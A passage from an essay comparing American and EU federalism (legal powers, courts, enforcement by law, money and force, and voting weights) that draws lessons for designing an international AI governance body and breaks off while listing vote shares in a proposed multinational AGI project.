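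The EU's nearest counterpart is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to establish the internal market or make it work better. The Council can act under it by qualified majority, so an outvoted government still has to comply. In 1998 the EU relied on this power to ban almost all tobacco advertising, because the treaty did not let it harmonise national laws to protect public health.

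Germany, which had voted against the ban, asked the Court of Justice to annul it and won. In the Tobacco Advertising judgment of 2000, the court held that the treaty gave the EU no general power to regulate the internal market. It accepted that differing national rules on magazine advertisements could obstruct cross-border magazine sales, but found that banning tobacco posters, or brand names on café ashtrays and parasols, did not make it easier to sell anything in another country. In 2003 the EU passed a narrower ban that covered the press, radio, the internet and sponsorship of cross-border events. Germany sued again and lost. The EU has since used Article 114 for many other laws, including most of its AI Act.

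The American commerce power and Article 114 grew for much the same reason. Both depend on a law's connection with trade, so they reach further as more firms sell across the whole union, even if the text stays the same. Courts have enforced an outer limit on each, but lawmakers have usually been able to respond with a redrafted law.

The EU treaties also contain two reserve powers. Article 352 lets the Council act unanimously, with the Parliament's consent, when the EU needs to act to meet its objectives but the treaties have not given it the power. Article 122 covers emergencies. In its 2025 resolution, the European Parliament criticised the Commission for relying on Article 122 in its €800 billion rearmament plan and urged it to keep the article for crises. The Parliament has its own reason to object, since Article 122 lets the Council act without it. Rivalry between central institutions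 can therefore help protect the member states.

### Courts as umpires

Article VI of the American Constitution makes federal law supreme when it conflicts with state law. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), after Congress had set up a national bank and Maryland had taxed its Baltimore branch. The list of federal powers in Article I, Section 8 does not mention banks, but Chief Justice John Marshall read it generously and held that a bank was a legitimate means of using the powers to tax, borrow and wage war. He also held that Maryland could not tax the bank, because a state that could tax it could destroy it.

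The EU's Court of Justice had no such clause to rely on in *Costa v ENEL* (1964). Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, had refused to pay an electricity bill of about 2,000 lire in protest at the nationalisation of Italy's power companies, which he said broke the European treaty. Italy's constitutional court ruled that the nationalisation law prevailed because parliament had passed it after ratifying the treaty. The Court of Justice held instead that European law prevails over later national laws, reasoning that common rules would soon differ from country to country if each country could override them by passing a new law.

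European governments tried to write the primacy of EU law into a constitutional treaty in 2004, but French and Dutch voters rejected it the following year. The Treaty of Lisbon mentions primacy only in an attached declaration. Primacy therefore still rests mainly on the court's own rulings, and national judges have been more willing to question it than American state judges have been to question Article VI.

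### Leaving the limits to politics

Herbert Wechsler, a law professor at Columbia, argued in 1954 that American states did not need much help from judges to protect them from the federal government. Each state had two senators, state legislatures drew the districts for the House, and the electoral college gave states a role in choosing the president. Wechsler thought a Congress and a president chosen in this way would be slow to intrude on the states.

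Five of the nine justices took a similar view in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985). The Court had to decide whether federal minimum wage and overtime rules applied to a city's transit workers. Since 1976 it had tried to shield the "traditional governmental functions" of states and cities from such laws, but judges could not agree on which functions were traditional. The majority gave up the attempt and held that the states should rely mainly on the political process for protection.

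The states' hold on that process had already weakened by then, because the Seventeenth Amendment had transferred the choice of senators from state legislatures to voters in 1913. Bednar also argues, against Wechsler's school, that elections can reward encroachment as well as deter it, so courts may be justified in intervening.

The Supreme Court did enforce limits on Congress again after *Garcia*. Besides its ruling in the radioactive waste case, it held in 1997 that Congress could not order county sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers. These rulings prevent the federal government from conscripting state officials, but it can still regulate the same subjects with its own officials.

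Under the Treaty of Lisbon, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft EU law breaches subsidiarity. Each country has two votes, split equally between the chambers if its parliament has two. Objections that account for a third of the votes, now 18 of 54, trigger a "yellow card", and the Commission must review the draft and give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it. The threshold is a quarter for proposals on freedom, security and justice, according to EU Monitor's *Yellow card (subsidiary control mechanism)*. Objections that account for a majority of the votes on an ordinary law trigger an "orange card", and the European Parliament or 55 per cent of the Council's members can then stop the draft. The European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism* counts three yellow cards and no orange ones.

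In 2012 national parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike in cross-border disputes. The Commission withdrew it but denied that it breached subsidiarity. In 2013, 14 parliamentary chambers, holding 19 votes between them, objected to a proposal for a European public prosecutor's office. The Commission kept the proposal, and in 2017 20 member states set up the office without the others. In 2016 parliaments in 11 countries objected to proposed stricter rules on the pay of workers whom firms send temporarily to another member state. The Commission kept that proposal too, and it became law in 2018.

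The strike proposal and the prosecutor's office both needed unanimity in the Council, so the objecting countries' governments could have blocked them or stayed out anyway. The rules on posted workers needed only a qualified majority and passed despite the objections. Ten of the 11 countries that objected were in central or eastern Europe, where firms stood to lose a wage advantage. Their parliaments probably cared more about what the law would do than about which level of government passed it.

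National parliaments now use the yellow card procedure much less. According to the European Commission, they sent 84 objections in 2013 and 14 in 2024, six of them from Sweden. No proposal in 2024 attracted more than six votes. The European Parliament says there is little evidence that the Commission significantly changes its proposals in response to objections, and wants to give national parliaments 12 weeks to object instead of eight. A conference of parliamentary committees has recommended ten weeks and lowering the yellow card threshold to a quarter of the votes. According to Agence Europe's *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*, the Commission opposes the lower threshold and says it would require a treaty change.

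### Who has the last word

Central law prevails only where the centre had the power to make it, so whoever decides whether it had that power can determine how much power the centre has. In the United States the Supreme Court decides, and state courts must follow it. The EU treaties give the Court of Justice the task of interpreting them, but several national constitutional courts hold that they may refuse to apply an EU act that is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers their country conferred.

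Germany's constitutional court used this doctrine against the EU for the first time on 5 May 2020. The European Central Bank (ECB) had bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds since 2015. The ECB has power over monetary policy, while member states keep most of their power over economic policy, and the German complainants said that the purchases had gone beyond monetary policy into economic policy. The Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018. The German judges called that court's reasoning on proportionality "not comprehensible" and held that both it and the ECB had exceeded their powers. They ruled that Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed within three months that it had weighed the economic side effects.

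The ECB released documents explaining its decisions, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued. The Commission began legal proceedings against Germany in 2021 but dropped them that December after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law, although neither court had withdrawn its position.

The Polish dispute went further in 2021, when Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, were incompatible with the Polish constitution. The Court of Justice had required that Polish courts be able to check whether new judges had been properly appointed, and had ordered changes to how Poland disciplined its judges. The tribunal said that the Court of Justice had no power to do this.

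On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Poland had broken EU law through these judgments. It held that national courts cannot decide the limits of the EU's powers for themselves (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). If they have doubts, they may refer a question to the EU court, whose answer is final. Under the ruling, a national court also cannot avoid the primacy of EU law by invoking its country's constitutional identity (Wahl, *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, 2026). These rules apply to all national courts, including Germany's. The court also found that the tribunal was not independent, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president.

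A commentary in Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) responded that the Court of Justice had itself exceeded its powers, since Poland had never given the EU authority over the status of its constitutional court. Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025) reports that a former prime minister from the Law and Justice party called the ruling a "usurpation". His party was in power when the disputed judges took their seats, but that has no bearing on whether the objection is correct.

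Each side's argument follows from its premises. The Court of Justice holds that the treaties define the EU's powers and that only one court can interpret them for everyone, since otherwise the EU would have 27 versions of its own law. The national courts hold that the treaties bind a country only because its constitution allowed it to ratify them, so its own judges must be able to decide how much it agreed to. The Court of Justice has a strong practical argument, because a rule that each member can reinterpret is not a common rule. But under its approach, governments must accept a central institution as the judge of the centre's powers. They have some protection because each nominates one of the court's judges and all the governments must agree to each appointment. American states have no comparable role, since the president nominates Supreme Court justices and the Senate confirms them.

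### What a founding treaty can settle in advance

A treaty can settle matters on which any breach would be obvious, such as who may coin money. It can also specify whether central rules are minimums or must be the same everywhere, which decisions need unanimity, and which court will hear disputes. It can explicitly make central law supreme, which would have avoided some of the argument in the EU that followed *Costa*. It can also require the centre to publish its evidence, so that a court can check something definite.

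When a power is defined by its purpose or effects, the founders can't fix its reach in advance. The framers of the US commerce clause lived in a country of farms and small ports and could not have known that it would cover wheat fed to a farmer's own animals. A narrower clause would have left Congress unable to deal with problems that no single state could manage, and it would have been difficult to widen by amendment.

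The text also cannot guarantee that either side will keep to it. In *The Theory and Practice of Contestatory Federalism*, Gardner studied nine federal or nearly federal countries and interviewed more than fifty scholars and officials. He found that regional governments push back against the centre, as Madison predicted, but that they also invent methods their constitutions never gave them, from quietly undermining national policies to refusing to obey national courts. He doubts that any constitution can keep the balance of power where its designers put it.

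The founders of a world body for AI would face the same choice between broad and narrow powers. If their treaty allowed the body to do whatever AI safety required, its powers could grow as AI spread into more of the economy, much as the commerce power did. A power to inspect data centres above a stated size would be much easier to limit, but it would not cover a dangerous system trained in a smaller one.

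## How central decisions get obeyed: law, money and force

The founders of a union also have to decide how the centre will get its decisions obeyed. The Articles of Confederation left this almost entirely to the states.

### Requests that the states could ignore

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could declare war, borrow money and raise an army, but it could not tax. It worked out what it needed, divided the total among the states and sent each a bill, known as a requisition. In 1782 and 1783 it asked for $10 million. By the end of 1783 the states had paid less than $1.5 million, according to *The Fathers of the Constitution*.

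The states had a clear legal duty to pay. In 1786 Congress sent them a requisition for $3,777,062 and described it as "obligatory on the States", according to the text reproduced in the online archive Documenting the American South. Historians often say it brought in $663 in cash.

*Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty 2009) quotes Edmund Randolph of Virginia, who complained that every state used "the probable delinquency of other States" as a pretext for its own. *Marginal Cost Sharing and the Articles of Confederation* (Dougherty and Cain 1997) argues that rational states would never have shared costs as the Articles intended, because each had an incentive to shirk.

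In 1785 Congress asked the states for $3 million, four times as much as the year before, and the legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the request, according to a textbook from Macmillan. Neither state had a major port, so they could not raise much from import duties and were already taxing their farmers heavily.

In March 1786 the Massachusetts legislature tried to pay the federal requisition by adding it to an already heavy tax bill, and by autumn several thousand armed men were shutting down county courts, according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*. Congress asked the states to fund troops. Cain and Dougherty (1999) found in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* that the states had enough money for a national army but did not provide it. A Massachusetts force, partly paid for by Boston merchants, put the rebels down.

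Congress twice asked for a tax of its own, a 5 per cent duty on most imports. The Articles required all thirteen states to agree to such a change. The first request, made in 1781, failed in December 1782, according to CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), and Congress tried again in 1783. *America under the Articles of Confederation* says that Rhode Island and New York blocked the tax, and that army officers at Newburgh, New York, threatened in March 1783 to seize the government unless Congress gave them their back pay.

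Congress could not stop the states from quarrelling over trade either. New York charged special fees on ships going to or from New Jersey and Connecticut. According to the Tax Foundation, New Jersey retaliated by charging New York City thirty shillings a month in tax for a lighthouse the city owned on the New Jersey shore. Rhode Island, North Carolina and Georgia printed large amounts of paper money and accepted it for taxes as it lost value. The Constitution of 1787 banned state paper money and let states tax imports only with Congress's consent.

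*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?* argues that Congress's difficulty in raising money through requisitions was a benefit of the system. This is a reasonable view of new spending, since a government that has to persuade thirteen legislatures will start fewer wasteful projects, but it is harder to defend for the wages of soldiers who had already fought.

### Hamilton's argument

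Alexander Hamilton thought the Articles of Confederation would have failed even with more responsible states. In Federalist 15 he blamed the principle of "legislation for states or governments" rather than for the individuals in them.

Hamilton argued that a law without a penalty is only advice. Courts and their officers can fine or arrest a person, but they cannot arrest a state government. If a state is determined to refuse, the centre can only send an army, so a union that legislates for governments must either leave its laws unenforced or fight its own members. In Federalist 16, Hamilton predicted that delinquent states would help one another and that the first such war would probably end in "a dissolution of the Union".

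He also saw that the system made disobedience easy. If state legislatures had to carry out central laws, they could defeat a law without open defiance by doing nothing or acting half-heartedly. If federal officers dealt directly with citizens, a state could block a law only by obstructing them openly, and its own judges and voters might object.

### Federal taxes, courts and officers

The new Congress adopted Hamilton's method in 1789. It taxed imports, and federal customs officers collected the money from merchants at the ports. These duties paid for most federal spending until the Civil War. Congress also set up federal district courts, each with a marshal to carry out its orders.

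The first serious resistance came from farmers in western Pennsylvania, who attacked the collectors of a federal whiskey tax. In 1794 a Supreme Court justice certified that the courts could no longer enforce the law there, and President George Washington called out nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states. The rebels scattered without a battle. Washington used force against individuals who had broken the law, and Pennsylvania's own militia marched with him.

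The Supreme Court later held that Congress may govern citizens but may not order state governments to do it on its behalf. Lawyers call such orders commandeering. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), Jay Printz, a Montana sheriff, challenged a federal law that made him run background checks on handgun buyers with his own staff and budget. The Court ruled for him 5–4. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the federal government would become far more powerful if it could draft the police of fifty states at no cost to itself. In 1998 the FBI began running the checks through a national system.

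Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that in Switzerland, Germany and the EU, member governments carry out many central laws, partly because people there think this protects the members' independence. Scalia replied that foreign practice was irrelevant to the meaning of the American Constitution. That may settle the legal question, but founders choosing a design still have to weigh Breyer's point. A member state that runs a central programme can adapt it to local conditions and keeps central officials out, but it also bears the cost of a policy it may have opposed.

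In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Court extended the rule. New Jersey wanted to legalise sports betting, but a federal law forbade most states to do so. The Court held that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law, just as it cannot order it to pass one. Congress could still have banned sports betting directly and used federal agents to enforce the ban. It has not done so, and more than thirty states now allow sports betting.

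Congress can often use funding to persuade states to do what it cannot order them to do. In 1984 it threatened to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the sums were small. In the 2012 health insurance case, however, it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. That funding made up more than a tenth of a typical state's budget, and the Court thought that states had no real choice.

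### National judges and officials in the EU

The EU relies on member governments to carry out its laws, an arrangement Hamilton said would fail. Yet most EU law takes effect, in large part because national judges enforce it.

In 1960 the Dutch firm Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged 8 per cent duty on it, up from 3 per cent. The European treaty forbade member states to raise duties on one another's goods. The Dutch government argued that the treaty bound only states, so a company could not rely on it in court. In 1963 the Court of Justice held that individuals can enforce a treaty rule in their own country's courts when the rule is clear and unconditional, a principle lawyers call direct effect.

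An importer who has paid too much has a reason to sue and will probably notice the breach before anyone in Brussels does. A judge from the country whose government broke the rule hears the case, and a government finds it much harder to defy its own courts than to ignore a letter from the Commission. If the judge is unsure what EU law requires, they can ask the Court of Justice and then apply the answer.

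Direct effect is weaker for directives than for regulations. An EU regulation applies in every member state as it stands, but a directive requires each state to pass its own law to carry it out. If a state fails to do so, a citizen can usually enforce a clear directive against the state but not against a private company. In *Francovich* (1991) the Court of Justice partly filled this gap by allowing people to claim damages from a state that had not put a directive into law. The claimants were Italian workers whose bankrupt employers owed them wages.

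National officials do most of the everyday work of carrying out EU law, from inspecting heaters to collecting customs duties. Young suggests that Americans argue about what Congress may regulate because they take its capacity to tax, spend and enforce for granted.

When a government fails to apply EU law, the Commission first writes to it, then issues a formal opinion, and can then bring the case to the Court of Justice. These steps are called infringement proceedings. The first judgment usually only establishes the breach and obliges the state to end it. If the state does not, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a fine.

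### Hungary's billion-euro fine

In December 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU asylum law by restricting access to the asylum procedure, unlawfully detaining applicants in transit zones and removing people without the required safeguards. Hungary closed the transit zones but left most of the system in place. Police kept forcing foreigners found without papers anywhere in Hungary into Serbia, with no individual assessment or appeal. *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter a napi 1 millió eurós uniós kényszerítő* (Bódog, 2026) describes the practice, drawing on the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group.

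On 13 June 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for every further day of delay. Telex's *European Court of Justice imposes €200 million fine on Hungary* (2024) reports that the Commission had suggested a daily penalty of only about €16,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-123/22* (2024) explains that the judges set the daily penalty so high because Hungary was deliberately avoiding a whole common policy and leaving other countries to receive and pay for the asylum seekers, which the earlier models would call shirking.

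Prime Minister Viktor Orbán called the ruling "outrageous and unacceptable", and his government did not pay. After Hungary missed the first deadline, the Commission gave it until 17 September (Telex, *Hungary misses deadline for paying €200 million fine imposed by ECJ*, 2024). The Commission then started deducting the fine from EU funds meant for Hungary (Arab News, *Hungary refuses to pay fines for breaking EU asylum rules*), as it had already done with Poland (Euronews, 2024).

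In 2025, the Commission's budget department told Szabó (2025), in *Regarding the Execution of the Judgment of the Court of Justice*, that Hungary had paid nothing itself and that the Commission had recovered €293 million plus interest through deductions. Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* (2026) put the total fine at €930 million by June 2026. At €1 million a day, it passed €1.1 billion in early December.

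The EU could therefore collect the money, but after two and a half years Hungary has still not fully complied. The fine costs it €365 million a year, a little under 0.2 per cent of its output. The breach was public and needed no detecting, but Orbán's government valued the policy more than the money.

Voters removed Orbán in April 2026, but his successor, Péter Magyar, did not change the asylum rules immediately. Zsiros (2026), in *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU*, reports that Magyar demanded a refund of the fine, calling it unfair because almost every other member state now wants tougher measures against illegal migration. He also pointed out that the next EU budget needs unanimous approval, which gives Hungary leverage.

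Two temporary Hungarian laws expire at the end of 2026. One declares a migration crisis, and the other makes people register their wish for asylum at a Hungarian embassy. Коммерсантъ's *Венгрия приближается к отмене миграционного штрафа ЕС* (2026) reports that Hungary's budget for next year leaves out the EU's €1 million-a-day fine. Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) reports that experts doubted letting the laws lapse would satisfy the court. Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026) reports that an MP from Magyar's party predicted on 2 December that the fine could soon end, but the Commission still insisted on full compliance.

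A larger sum may have had more influence. The EU had frozen roughly €35 billion since 2022 because of corruption and weakened courts in Hungary, and Magyar won largely by promising to recover that money, according to Euromaidan Press' *The €35 billion Hungary lost while Orbán picked fights with Brussels*. Wahl's *Hungary* (2026) reports that the Commission offered in May 2026 to release €16.4 billion in return for reforms. If the money did change Hungarian policy, it did so only after about four years and an election.

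Deductions work only if the centre has money to withhold. The EU sends Hungary billions of euros a year, whereas the Congress of 1786 had little to withhold from New Jersey. An international body that only collected contributions would have the same weakness as that Congress.

### Supervising large banks directly

For banks, the EU gave a central institution its own inspectors. During the euro area's debt crisis, several governments had to rescue banks that national supervisors had treated too gently, and the costs threatened the whole currency. Since November 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, while national authorities supervise the rest. A bank comes under direct ECB supervision if it meets any of these conditions:

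- It has assets of more than €30 billion.
- It has assets of more than €5 billion, and they exceed 20 per cent of its country's output.
- It is one of the three largest banks in its country.
- It has assets of more than €5 billion and does over a fifth of its business in other participating countries.
- It has requested or received help from the euro area's rescue funds.

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises about 110 banking groups, which hold more than four fifths of the euro area's banking assets. National authorities supervise roughly 2,000 smaller banks under ECB guidelines, and the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them if it thinks this necessary. Only the ECB can grant or withdraw a banking licence, whatever the bank's size. Its inspectors work in teams with national ones. Banks pay fees that cover the cost of ECB supervision, so a government cannot weaken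 the supervisor by refusing to contribute.

L-Bank, a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, was well over the €30 billion threshold but argued that its business was so safe that German supervisors could handle it. The EU courts rejected this argument in 2017 and on appeal in 2019. A numerical threshold avoids many of the case-by-case disputes that subsidiarity produces, though it can miss a small bank that is about to cause trouble. The ECB's power to take over the supervision of smaller banks is meant for such cases.

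The ECB applies Hamilton's method to a limited number of banks. It deals directly with each bank rather than its government, and it can fine or close the bank without an army. The method suits banks because they need a licence and keep much of their property where courts can reach it.

### Who has the money and the soldiers

The figures below compare the two unions' resources. They are rounded and describe the mid-2020s.

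| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Central spending, share of output | 23% | 1% |
| Spending by member states and local governments from their own funds, share of output | 12% | 49% |
| Central forces on active duty | 1.3 million | None |
| Forces of the member states | 430,000 in the National Guard | Over 1 million |

Central spending was once small in the United States too. In 1929 the federal government spent about 3 per cent of output, less than the states and cities did. According to Young, the federal government later grew partly because the states were slow to build modern regulatory and welfare programmes, which left it room to do so. European countries had built such programmes before the EU existed, and he expects these countries to resist giving them up.

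Most of the EU's revenue comes from something much like a requisition, with each government paying a share based on its national income. But these governments do pay. In 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, refused to pay a £1.7 billion surcharge by the deadline. Britain paid in two instalments the next year, after a rebate had roughly halved the bill. Hamilton was wrong to think that requisitions must always fail. They can work when the sums are small, every member can see who has paid, and late payers owe interest, though the EU has never had to fund a war this way.

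Opponents of the American Constitution worried less about money than about a federal army that could crush the states. In Federalist 46, Madison replied that a country could keep at most one percent of its population in a standing army, which for the United States meant 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers. The states could oppose this army with nearly half a million militiamen, outnumbering it by at least sixteen to one.

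The regular forces are still below Madison's limit, at about 0.4 per cent of the population, but the independent militia has disappeared. Most states neglected theirs, and from 1903 Congress paid to turn the volunteer units into the National Guard, with federal equipment and training standards. Since 1933 Guard members have also belonged to a federal reserve force, so the president can call up the soldiers Madison expected to resist the federal government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that governors could not stop the federal government from sending their Guard units to train in Central America.

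Governors normally command the National Guard in their states. One federal law lets the president take command during an invasion or rebellion, or if he cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". In June 2025 President Donald Trump used it, over Governor Gavin Newsom's objection, to send about 4,000 California Guard members to Los Angeles, where people were protesting against immigration raids. No president had overridden a governor in this way since 1965. A federal judge ruled against Trump, but an appeals court let the deployment continue during the case.

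Trump then ordered Guard troops to Portland and Chicago, and Oregon and Illinois sued. On 23 December 2025 the Supreme Court refused, for the time being, to let the Chicago deployment go ahead. The majority thought that "regular forces" probably meant the military, so the president could call up the Guard under this statute only where the military could legally enforce the law but would not be enough to do so. A week later Trump announced that he would withdraw the Guard from all three cities. In January 2026, during protests in Minneapolis, he threatened to use the Insurrection Act, a separate law that allows soldiers to do police work.

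Madison expected the states to unite against a central government that misused its army. Instead, Texas sent its National Guard members to Illinois over the Illinois governor's objections. Party loyalty mattered more than the states' common interest in controlling their own forces, and a court, not a coalition of states, blocked the president's deployment in Chicago.

The EU has no army, and its treaties leave national security to each member state. Its border agency, Frontex, is building a corps of 10,000 officers, but they take instructions from the country that hosts them, so the Commission could not have sent them to open an asylum office on Hungary's border. Member governments would probably have given the EU far fewer lawmaking powers if it could also send troops.

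### Which rules can do without force

A centre without soldiers can enforce a rule well if private people gain from enforcing it and their courts are independent. Customs duties are the clearest case. The centre can also control firms that need its licence to operate, as the ECB does with large banks. Fines and deductions can make a government perform a duty it finds merely expensive or inconvenient, as long as the fine costs more than compliance and the centre can collect it.

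Law and money secure obedience much less reliably when a government believes its security or hold on office depends on breaking a rule. They also work slowly, which matters most when the damage is permanent. Refunding a customs duty leaves an importer about where it started, but a fine paid in 2026 does not help someone whom Hungarian police pushed into Serbia in 2021.

If a government secretly trained a dangerous AI system for its military, a daily fine could begin only after someone had discovered the project, and the government might gladly pay it. To prevent the breach, an international body would need inspectors on site beforehand or control over something essential to the project, such as its chips. Military force would be a poor substitute, because some of the states most able to build such a system have nuclear weapons, and a war to enforce the rule could do more harm than the breach.

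## How votes are shared between large and small members

Governments obey central decisions more readily when they accept how those decisions were made, which depends partly on how many votes each government had. Suppose a union has one state of 9 million people and nine states of 1 million each. If votes follow population, the large state has half of them and nothing can pass without it. If each state has one vote, six small states with a third of the people can outvote the other four. A voting rule cannot give equal weight to every person and to every state unless all the states have the same population.

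### The American compromise

At the Philadelphia convention in 1787, Virginia's delegates proposed a Congress in which larger states would have more votes in both houses. New Jersey's delegates wanted to keep one vote per state, as under the Articles of Confederation. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that if the large states insisted, the small ones might look for a foreign ally. On 16 July the convention voted, by five states to four, to base the House of Representatives on population and give every state an equal vote in the Senate. The population count for the House included three fifths of enslaved people, so slaveholding states gained seats for people who could not vote.

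Each US state has two senators, whatever its population. At the first census, in 1790, Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. California now has about 39 million people, 67 times as many as Wyoming. The 26 smallest states elect a majority of the Senate with about 18 per cent of the population. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators, so senators from the 21 smallest states, which have about 11 per cent of the population, could block them.

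The small states have never voted together as a bloc. Wyoming elects Republican senators, while the senators from Vermont, the next smallest state, caucus with the Democrats. James Madison correctly told the Constitutional Convention that the states would divide over slavery rather than size. Equal representation in the Senate has therefore protected small states from a danger that has rarely arisen. Its main effect today is to help whichever party does better in small states.

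The rule that each state has an equal vote in the Senate has been very stable, because the Constitution forbids any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote without that state's consent. A small state such as Wyoming would have to agree to give up its equal vote. The rule's survival is therefore poor evidence that people in large states such as California think it fair.

### The EU's double test

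The EU counts both member states and population in the same vote. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, ministers adopt about 80 per cent of EU laws by qualified majority. A proposal from the Commission passes if at least 55 per cent of member states, now 15 of the 27, vote for it and those states contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. If fewer than four states oppose a proposal, it passes even if the states supporting it contain less than 65 per cent of the population.

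The populations come from an official table that the Council updates every January. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (Council of the European Union, 2025) sets out the table for 2026, in which Germany has 18.47 per cent of the population and Malta 0.13 per cent, a ratio of about 145 to 1. The 14 largest states have 90 per cent of the people but cannot pass a law on their own, because they are one state short. Germany, France and Italy have 47 per cent, more than enough to make a law fail the population test, but they cannot block it without a fourth state, which could be as small as Malta.

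In January 2026 EU governments voted on a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc. Tuoi Tre News' *EU states back record South America trade accord after 25 years* (2026) reported that 21 states voted for it. Austria, France, Hungary, Ireland and Poland voted against, and Belgium abstained. Those six states have 31.4 per cent of the EU's population, so the supporters had 68.6 per cent and the agreement passed.

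If Italy had also opposed the Mercosur free trade agreement, it would have failed. The 20 states still in favour would have been five more than necessary, but they would have had only 55.4 per cent of the EU's population. Belga News Agency's *EU member states approve Mersocur free trade agreement* reports that the agreement lacked a qualified majority in December 2025, when Italy objected, and that the Commission then offered changes on farming to win Italy over.

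France lost this vote even though President Emmanuel Macron called his country's political forces "unanimous" in rejecting the agreement, Sexton and Burke (2026) reported in *EU countries greenlight Mercosur free trade deal*. So the EU can overrule its second-largest member on an issue that matters greatly to that member, at least in trade. Opponents too few to block a proposal can still ask ministers to postpone the decision and look for a compromise if they reach 55 per cent of either blocking requirement, according to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*.

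### Where one government can still block the rest

Ministers must still agree unanimously on most foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the harmonisation of sales taxes and similar indirect taxes, the EU's long-term budget and some matters of justice and social security, according to the Council of the European Union's *Unanimity*. An abstention does not block a decision, so a government that dislikes a measure can let it through without voting for it.

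Hungary held up €6.6 billion of military aid for Ukraine throughout 2025. It dropped its objection in June 2026, two months after Viktor Orbán lost power (Zavadska, *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid*, 2026), but the EU countries agreed to release the money only in September (Euronews, *EU countries agree to release long-stalled €6.6 billion in Ukraine aid*, 2026). In October, Hungary was also about to lift its veto on Ukraine's membership talks (Euronews, *Hungary set to lift veto on Ukraine's EU membership talks*, 2026).

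On 27 November 2026 EU leaders finished 14 hours of talks without agreeing on a €45 billion loan to Ukraine or on the next long-term budget. Eyal (2026), in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, attributes the failure over the loan partly to vetoes from Slovakia, Hungary and the Czech Republic and partly to a dispute about who should pay. Bulgaria did not intend to take part either, according to The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (2026). Majority voting would have removed the vetoes, but Germany and the others would still have had to agree on who should pay.

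Vetoes can also lead the centre to stretch its other powers. The EU used to renew its freeze on Russian central bank assets every six months, and each renewal required a unanimous vote. In December 2025 the Council froze about €210 billion indefinitely under Article 122, the emergency power, which requires only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the decision. It protected the freeze from a veto, but governments that value their vetoes now have to worry about how the EU will use Article 122 next.

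In September 2026 eleven countries, including Germany, France and Spain, called on the EU to explore qualified majority voting in foreign policy, according to Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026). Together they have 62 per cent of the EU's population, but the treaties require every member to agree to the change, including those that use their vetoes most.

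Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) concludes that unanimity, which gives every member a veto, slows decisions but makes states more willing to join an organisation and comply with it. Security organisations are especially likely to use unanimity. Without vetoes on foreign policy, some EU members might never have agreed to make foreign policy together.

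### Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

When the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, began in 1958, its six members had 17 votes between them. West Germany, France and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass by qualified majority.

Luxembourg had 6 per cent of the votes for about 0.2 per cent of the people, but its single vote could never change the result on these proposals, which needed 12 votes to pass. The other five members all had even numbers of votes, so their total in favour was always even. Luxembourg's vote was therefore unnecessary if they reached 12 and not enough if they had 10 or fewer.

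The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who popularised it in 1965, measures how often a member's vote changes the result. It is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which that member would decide the outcome. With five other members, each voting yes or no, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. West Germany's four votes were decisive when the others cast between 8 and 11 yes votes, which happens in 10 of the 32 combinations, so its index was 10/32, or 0.31. Belgium's was 6/32, or 0.19, and Luxembourg's was zero.

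The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but real governments have allies. A state that often votes with the majority may get what it wants without ever casting a decisive vote. The index is therefore a poor guide to who will win a particular vote, but it is useful for identifying members whose votes can never change the result under the rules.

### The votes in a proposed AGI project

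In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that a group of democracies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out how the members would vote, mostly in proportion to their equity, or share of ownership:

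- The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity.
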